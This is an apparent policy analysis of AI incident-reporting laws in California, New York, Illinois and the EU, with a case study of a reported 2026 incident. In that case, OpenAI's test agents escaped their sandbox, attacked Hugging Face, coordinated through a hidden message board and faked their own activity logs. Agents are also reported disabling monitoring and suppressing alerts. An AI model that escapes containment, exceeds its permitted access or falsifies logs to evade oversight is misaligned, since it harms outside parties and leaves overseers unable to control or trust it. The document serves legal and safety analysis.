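A developer might also try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many small sites. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulation to test whether this is feasible.

The simulated developer is rich and determined. Each of its sites has at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips, the size above which a proposed international agreement would require registration. The sites exchange data over ordinary internet connections. The developer has up to two years, during which the authority searches for it using satellite images, electricity records and inspections. The simulation calculates how many operations the sites perform, then deducts the losses from sharing results infrequently and in compressed form.

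On these assumptions, the developer could reach 10^25 operations with about $31 million of hardware and 10^26 with about $3.8 billion. Ten times the compute costs more than 120 times as much because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The 10^26 model would also be only as good as a well-designed model trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre.

The simulation extrapolates far beyond published training runs. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the Californian threshold, and the main efficiency estimates come from much smaller experiments. Rahman also assumes the developer has as much fresh training text as it needs. He considers the basic finding robust but the figures above 10^26 very uncertain, and accepts that the extra cost makes the method unattractive at present.

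Splitting a training run across several data centres makes it harder to detect but doesn't change the developer's duties, because the AI Act and the state laws count a model's operations wherever they take place. A company that hides a run this way deprives the authority of physical evidence, but if it then sells the model, outsiders can estimate the compute from the model's performance. Secret training makes more sense for a government or criminal group that wants to keep the model to itself, and such a group would be unlikely to file incident reports anyway.

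Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and requiring owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because a developer could disguise the traffic. California would need a new law to track chips or register clusters, because SB 53 regulates developers and does not create a register of hardware.

### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

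The revenue threshold in the state laws leaves a smaller gap than it may seem to, because a young company with a frontier model must report critical safety incidents even if its revenue is below the threshold. A more serious gap is that the laws miss any company whose capable model falls below the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

DeepSeek did this with R1. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, also took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, less than a third of the EU threshold.

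These laws can cover foreign companies. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and New York's law covers models that operate partly in the state. Enforcement is harder, because a fine has little effect on a company with no offices, sales or assets in the jurisdiction.

Oversight is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameter values others need to run it. The authority cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer may also know little about how people use them, as Bommasani and colleagues note in discussing how to measure a model's impact. An open-weight developer could therefore comply fully with an incident-reporting law and have almost nothing to report.

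Open models follow the leading closed ones closely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer.

If the lag is about a year, a compute threshold can give early warning of a dangerous capability, because it is likely to appear first in a large model whose developer has to report. The authority then has perhaps a year to act before similar models spread beyond its reach.

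### Designating models by capability

The EU's main remedy is to let the European Commission designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's size, training data, energy use, benchmark results and user numbers. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria miss.

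Designation could cover a distilled model, an efficient Chinese model or a model that depends heavily on inference, because a benchmark measures what a model can do regardless of how the developer built it. But developers would be less certain in advance whether a model is covered, since test results come only after training and user numbers only after release. That uncertainty would be a serious defect in a rule about how to train a model, but it matters less for incident reporting, because many of the incidents that concern an authority happen after release.

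Outsiders can check a model's capability more easily than its compute, since they can rerun the tests on any model they can access. Epoch AI already screens models in a similar way. It searches leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that score as well as those known to have passed 10^25 operations, and then estimates their compute. A public office could use the same method to list candidates for designation.

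Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers don't agree on which properties make a model dangerous or how to measure them. A reporting law is meant to collect evidence before researchers settle those questions, so a law that waits for proof of danger would start too late. The objection is weaker against Annex XIII because its test is whether a model is as capable or influential as the leading ones, and it doesn't require proof of danger.

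### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. They suggest duties might begin when a company's annual spending on AI research and development or on compute passes a certain amount. The duties could then cover activities not tied to a particular model, such as protecting valuable algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees.

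A test based on a developer's spending can detect growth that a test based on a model's training compute misses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship model, GPT-5, took less compute to train.

A test based on a company's spending would also avoid some difficult questions about what to count toward a compute threshold. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should also be covered because of its origin. Similar problems would arise if models began to learn continuously in use, since all their computation might then count as training.

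Bommasani and colleagues object that company-level tests, such as headcount, can cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI and can miss small but influential developers. A test based on AI spending would exclude those large firms but could still miss developers like DeepSeek, which became influential at low cost.

A company can predict its spending better than it can predict the Commission's decisions, but the law would have to define what counts as AI research. Auditors could check the spending figure. Other outsiders would struggle to do so because most leading developers have not had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI, for example, had to rely on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Bommasani and colleagues warn about rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, citing "widespread null compliance" with an earlier AI rule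 in New York.

Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering another company-based approach, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Deciding which companies belong to it would still require a threshold for what counts as a frontier developer.

### Adding inference to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then count as a 10^26 model if it used about 1,000 times the normal computation for each answer.

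This would address the inference gap directly but make the law much less predictable. The conversion rate depends on the task, so the same model might be above the threshold for mathematics and below it for writing. It also depends on settings that a user or another company may choose after the model's release. The rule could in principle cover very small models, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23 operations.

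Inference compute would also be difficult to verify. The company that runs a model knows how much computation each answer takes, but its customers usually don't, and detailed monitoring could expose what they ask. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. But they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Open-weight models on private computers are even harder to monitor. For an incident-reporting law, capability tests are a more practical way to account for inference, provided the tester gives the model plenty of time to answer.

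### The defence of a simple threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, since a threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to rank models by risk. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high threshold automatically spares small developers because the largest training runs are so expensive.

The largest developers are also likely to stay above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. Epoch AI identified the first, xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan think the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds. For that period, they worry that the thresholds will cover too much.

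This defence works well for deciding which companies to watch, but less well for incident reporting in the states, where a covered company doesn't have to report a serious incident if it involves a smaller model. A legislature could fix this without abandoning the compute test by requiring every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving any of its models. Developers would know in advance that they were covered, and the narrow definition of a critical safety incident would limit the number of reports. The requirement still wouldn't cover developers with no model above the threshold, so the states would need a designation power like the Commission's to reach them.

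## Deciding which incidents must be reported

A company often has only a few days and incomplete information when it decides whether to file an incident report, so the law has to make clear which incidents count. An incident definition has five parts: the type of event, how severe the harm must be, how the AI must have contributed to it, which stages of the model's life are covered (training, testing, internal use or release), and when the reporting deadline starts to run. One strict part can limit reporting even if the others are broad. For example, a law that covers every type of accident will still produce few reports if it only counts accidents that kill someone.

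### Four kinds of incident in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions. A developer must report:

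- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

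A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this definition, however large. Deaths that one model causes on separate occasions may not count as a single incident.

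These tests treat injury to people and damage to property very differently. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if it causes any bodily injury, such as when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escapes control and breaks a technician's wrist. If the same agent destroyed data worth $900 million but hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived its monitors.

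Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious weakness, because thieves would need time to put a stolen model to use, and an authority could do the most to limit the damage before anyone is hurt.

SB 53's whistleblower section, in AGORA's copy of the law, has a wider wording that also counts theft of model weights leading to property damage or loss. But that wording only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't widen the company's duty to report. New York's original bill went further. In the New York State Senate's text, theft, escape or accidental release of the weights, or autonomous model behaviour that no user had requested, was a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law replaced this definition with California's.

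Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm, but it leaves much to the developer's judgement. Suppose a model deletes a log entry to hide a failed test. Engineers could disagree about whether this is a minor fault or the first sign that the model will evade oversight when more is at stake, and the developer has to report it only if it takes the second view.

None of the three laws requires the model to have been released, and their reporting forms must record whether an incident was associated with internal use. It is less clear whether the laws cover a model still in training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a model halfway through training does not yet qualify. But the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has only started to train such a model, which suggests that it does.

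### The EU's list of harms

The EU starts from the harm instead of the model's behaviour. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
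- serious harm to property or the environment

It makes no difference whether the model escaped control or simply made a mistake.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 sets fixed deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, whose duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

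The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the definition of "serious incident" would apply to high-risk systems. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the same definition applies to them, so the guidance suggests how the Commission might interpret it in their case.

Under the draft, an AI system has caused a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without the system's error, even if a person made the final decision. For example, if a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis, the system has indirectly caused the harm to the patient. Many AI systems only advise people, so a law that covered only direct causes would miss most of their errors. The draft does not cover harm that results from unexpected errors by the system's users.

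The draft is stricter about severity. To count as serious, damage to property should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its intended use. Under the first test, €4 million of damage to a bridge that cost €100 million would not be serious, while destroying a cheap phone would be. The draft lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against the percentage.

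The Act does not explicitly require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious. Under the Commission's interpretation, however, providers would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action.

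For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "without undue delay" as a number of days. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

| Result of the incident | Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Article 73, high-risk systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
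| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", harming people's collective interests in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rights | 15 days | 15 days |

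These deadlines apply to the first report. Signatories of the Code must then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day deadline applies to weight theft even if nobody is hurt. But the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A company whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that the Act did not oblige it to report the theft. A signatory to the Code would find this harder to argue, because the Code names weight theft.

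Some evidence suggests that companies report incidents of this kind. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about recent hacking by their models before it became public. The companies did so before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

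### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline and a 15-day deadline can differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days start from "discovering" the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the EU Code, the deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

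Suppose an AI agent running a warehouse machine seriously injures a worker on 1 March. On 4 March the developer finds logs suggesting that it had lost control of the agent, and on 25 March its engineers confirm this. A report would be due by 7 March in Illinois and by 19 March under the EU Code. In California it would be due by 19 March if finding the logs counts as discovery, but by 9 April if only the confirmation does. The Illinois and California deadlines could therefore fall up to 33 days apart, although the stated reporting periods differ by only 12 days.

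Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads California's law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. Under that reading, a developer could delay its report by investigating slowly. Governor Hochul had proposed the same rule for New York, but the state's legislators negotiated a 72-hour deadline that also applies when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

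New York's final wording is still ambiguous. It requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer might claim that it can choose the later deadline. Illinois avoids this problem by using reasonable belief alone.

For high-risk systems, the 15-day reporting period can start before the provider knows about the incident. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the period runs, "where applicable", from when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Providers therefore need contracts that require their customers to tell them about incidents quickly.

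### Four invented events

The table shows the differences in particular cases. It assumes that the company is a frontier developer in all three states, has a model with systemic risk in the EU and has signed the Code. It also assumes that the duties for high-risk systems have begun.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
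| Hackers steal model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A released agent permanently deletes a customer's data, worth $3 million | No report | No report | Probably a report within 15 days | Report only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| A model deceives its monitors during internal use | Report within 15 days if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same, within 72 hours | No report | No report |
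| Testers find a dangerous fault and fix it before release | No report | No report | No report | No report |

Under the state laws, the stolen model's value would not affect whether the weight theft must be reported, even if it exceeded $1 billion. The damage must come from something the model does, such as evading control, and here hackers stole the model.

In the EU, whether the company must report the deletion depends on whether the data counts as property and whether its loss is serious. The Act and the draft guidance don't fully settle these questions. If the customer were a hospital and the data were patient records, the company might have to report within two days, because under the draft, permanent loss of such records is a sign that a disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible.

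The state laws cover the deceptive model because they treat its deception as a warning sign, but the EU's definition excludes it because nobody has suffered any of the listed harms. If the model had also copied its own weights out of secure storage, the Code's five-day deadline would apply.

Suppose the fault found in testing was a way of phrasing requests that made the model give usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Under the Code, this would be a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Signatories must report patterns that they can reasonably connect to an actual serious incident, and these patterns can include near misses, but they don't have to report a near miss by itself. An authority might still learn of the fault from the company's risk assessments, depending on how much detail the company included.

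The state laws would thus require a report only on the deception, while the EU rules would require reports on the theft and probably the deleted data. A legislature that copied either definition would leave out events the other includes, and one that combined them would still not cover the near miss.

### The case for a high line

The main argument for a narrow definition of a reportable incident is that too many reports can overwhelm a small office. Short deadlines add to the volume, since a company that must report within days may send in guesses.

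The best-documented example of over-reporting comes from data protection. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to notify an authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Organisations that fail to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Notifying unnecessarily carries no fine, so a cautious lawyer will usually advise a client to notify.

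In the United Kingdom, then still in the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week on its breach line in the first months. About a third concerned breaches that callers did not need to report. In roughly the first year, the office received about 14,000 breach reports, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 cases. Only about 17.5 percent of these required the organisation to take any action, and fewer than 0.5 percent ended in a fine or a formal improvement plan.

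These figures show that a low threshold combined with a short deadline can produce many reports that need no response. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

A low threshold may still be justified even though about 4.7 reports required no action for every report that did. The extra reports are a modest burden if the useful ones prevent serious harm. Reports that require no action can also help an authority notice a pattern, such as the same software failing at many companies.

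The GDPR is also an imperfect comparison for frontier AI because it applies to millions of organisations. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two companies that counted as frontier developers under SB 53, OpenAI and xAI, and they are unlikely to overwhelm a state office with reports of stolen weights.

The number of minor harms from released models depends on how much people use them, not on how many companies there are. If people gave a company's agents 100 million tasks a day and one task in a million damaged somebody's property, the company would have 36,500 incidents a year. A high reporting threshold makes sense for these harms, while theft of model weights and deception by models in internal use are probably rare enough for a much lower one.

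### Different lines for different levels of automation

American road-safety regulators have used more than one threshold for years. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that required more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order distinguished driver assistance, which requires a human to watch the road throughout, from automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task.

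For driver assistance, companies had to report a crash only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. For automated driving systems, companies also had to report minor crashes, but they could do so once a month. The lower threshold applied to the newer technology, where no human driver was responsible for preventing a crash.

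Companies had to report a crash if the software had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, without having to decide whether it had caused the crash. This rule covers some crashes that had nothing to do with the software, but it is quick to apply, and a company can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver. An AI law could similarly require a report if an agent had access to the damaged system shortly before the damage, and leave the question of cause for later.

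NHTSA's first data, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, contained 392 driver-assistance crashes and 130 crashes of automated driving systems. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 (83 percent), the kind of crash the lower threshold was meant to capture.

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported to NHTSA. It had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without such data might learn of a crash only when a customer complained. NHTSA warned against using the counts to rank manufacturers. Incident counts for AI developers would have the same problem, since a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

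NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now had five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. They had to report minor crashes of automated systems only if the property damage exceeded $1,000, which was still a lower threshold than the one for driver-assistance systems.

AI law could similarly distinguish agents that act on their own from models whose users approve each step. The state laws do this only for catastrophic risks, which include cyberattacks and crimes if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

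### Near misses in aviation

Serious accidents are rare in well-run industries, so people who wait for them learn slowly. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm each time it occurs, independently of other occurrences. On average, it will occur harmlessly 99 times before it first causes serious harm. If the law required reports only of actual harm, the authority would receive no reports of those harmless occurrences.

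Aviation learned from a 1974 crash that airlines need to share reports of near misses. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

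American aviation now combines narrow mandatory reporting with broad voluntary reporting. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and of a short list of serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire. The board typically records 1,000 to 2,000 civil aviation accidents a year.

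Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report almost any safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 and which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports. It also has no power to punish anyone, which helps encourage reporting. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

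Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report. The EU therefore requires pilots and other aviation staff to report listed types of safety occurrence within 72 hours, even when no harm follows. The list makes the duty workable, because "something that could have gone wrong" is too vague for a compulsory rule.

An AI law would need a list of reportable near misses for the same reason. Every failed attempt to misuse a chatbot is arguably a near miss, and reporting them all would be useless. A short list might include an interrupted theft of model weights, an agent that left its permitted environment, and a dangerous capability that testers found only after the company had approved the model for release.

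Aviation's protection for people who file reports would be harder to copy. Removing names works there because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company had filed an anonymous report. A promise not to penalise the company for what it reports would be more useful. Individual employees would also need protection. In California they can report through a portal that, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, is open to the public as well as developers. But the Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting employees who warn that a critical safety incident might happen, even if they use internal channels.

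Mandatory near-miss reports do not need short deadlines. California already requires large frontier developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and New York and Illinois will too when their laws take effect in January 2027. A legislature could require developers to attach a list of near misses to these summaries and keep the 72-hour or 15-day deadline for events that need an immediate response.

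## Applying California's incident threshold to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the event. The office was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth, which concerns deception, is less clear, partly because of evidence that appeared after the office gave its view.

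### What happened and when it became public

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November.

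Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to the test. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, around 700 of them joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

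Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already testified at a 10 August hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. If it had, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have run out by 5 August, since the company knew by 21 July that its agents were responsible.

### Three definitions that require serious harm

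All four of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require a frontier model, so the intrusion qualifies only if at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train. In public debate, people have mostly assumed that one did and focused on what the agents did.

The definition concerning model weights doesn't fit an attack by a model on another company's systems, and the attack injured nobody.

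The loss of control is easy to show. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its agents' escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The definition concerning catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the intrusion. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either would meet the definition's conduct requirement. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to that total. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data, and no public account suggests a loss close to $1 billion.

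### The deception clause

The remaining definition doesn't require harm. It applies if a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents defeated OpenAI's controls by leaving the test environment, but they did not necessarily deceive anyone at OpenAI. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count, because the clause covers only deception of the developer. The falsified logs are much better evidence. Developers use logs to find out what a model has done, so a model that fakes them is subverting the monitoring. Agents that hide their activity to keep looking for test answers still seem to be subverting it even if, as OpenAI could argue, they only want to cheat and not to escape supervision.

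Whether the evaluation exception applies depends on what "this behavior" means. It most naturally refers to the behaviour the clause has just described, deceiving the developer to get around its controls. On that reading, the exception does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment, break into another company or falsify logs.

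A lawyer for OpenAI could put more weight on the word "context". In a hacking test, testers invite a model to get past security measures, and OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for it, so some deception was foreseeable. But if the exception covered everything a model does during any evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant, and courts usually avoid reading statutes that way. The exception's purpose also supports the narrower reading. Researchers often tempt models to deceive them, and having to report every time a model did so would discourage such tests. Deception that surprises the testers is different, because they learn something from it about how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to deceive.

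An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates the distinction. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit the escape but not the internet access.

Whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to judge. Hundreds of agents cooperated in attacking an outside company and concealed some of what they did, and their developer did not notice for days. Agents that go this far for test answers might also attack a hospital or a power company. But the known harm was limited, the agents were not trying to hurt anyone, and OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. SB 53 also does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase. The discovery that the agents would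 falsify logs probably was an increase over the risk as OpenAI understood it before the test, but not over the risk that the models had posed all along. OpenAI's earlier understanding makes more sense as the baseline in a reporting law, because a regulator needs to know when an earlier assessment turns out to be wrong.

There is therefore a good argument that the intrusion was reportable, but the statute does not settle the question, and the company makes the first judgement. The emergency office gave its view 16 days before METR published the finding about the logs. If OpenAI first learned of the falsification from that report, a new 15-day period would have ended on 10 September. OpenAI may well have known earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another research group involved in the investigation, agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated the problem. They also looked only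 at 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

In the text of SB 53 held by AGORA, the exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause. If a developer lost control of an agent during a test and the agent killed someone, the developer would have to report the death whatever the purpose of the test. Deleting the exception would therefore leave the injury requirement in the other definitions unchanged. Press summaries have made the law look narrower than it is. KQED wrote that it "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

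A later disclosure fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did this during ordinary work, the evaluation exception could not apply, and only deception and risk would be in dispute. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information about the reports it has reviewed.

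### Did the legislature draw the line too narrowly?

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This principle is reasonable, since the state would learn little about dangerous models from a theft of OpenAI's billing records, and California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. But at Hugging Face the models were the attackers. A data-breach law puts the duty to disclose on the victim, so it might require a disclosure from Hugging Face but not from the company whose agents broke in.

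The intrusion fits the legislature's stated aims, which suggest wider reporting, much better than it fits the law's definitions. The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". SB 53's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and say that reports should help the government respond to new capabilities that may threaten the public.

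State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but regarded the work as unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047's critics had been wrong and that the bill would have covered the intrusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, argued that SB 1047 would have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control.

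These arguments combine two complaints. Audits and security duties might have prevented the intrusion, while a wider incident definition would only have ensured that the state heard about it. OpenAI announced the intrusion within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, so a reporting duty would have added little to what the state knew, although a required report might have included details that OpenAI did not publish. The duty would have mattered more for incidents that a company did not disclose.

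### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener's claim can be tested against the bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means:

- a covered model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- theft, escape, accidental release or similar misuse of its weights
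- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The intrusion fits the first description, because OpenAI had asked for hacking but not for an attack on Hugging Face. It also fits the third, because the controls meant to contain the agents failed. The bill's reporting clause had no exception for evaluations. Other parts of the bill excused developers from some duties while they were only training or evaluating a model, which suggests that the drafters deliberately left such an exception out of the reporting clause.

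The harder part is showing that the intrusion increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 1047, critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. The harm did not have to occur, but OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. A good answer is that the risk rose while hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills were loose on the internet without their developer's knowledge. New York's original bill would have avoided the dispute by requiring only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

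The model would have had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as pass 10^26 operations. Assuming it did, Wiener is probably right, though his claim is less certain than he makes it sound. OpenAI would have had to report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident or having enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. The report was due by 24 July if the 72 hours began on 21 July, but it was due months earlier, possibly in time to prevent the attack, if the irregular activity in May already justified a reasonable belief.

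### Other intrusions and the state's lawsuit

Mission Local confirms that SB 53 also did not cover several other intrusions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, and Meta later reported unauthorised access by its own systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

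The attorney general's complaint describes other cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. It also alleges that the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A private lawsuit against five AI developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Even if the allegations in both lawsuits are true, none of these events would obviously meet SB 53's definitions, since nobody appears to have been hurt.

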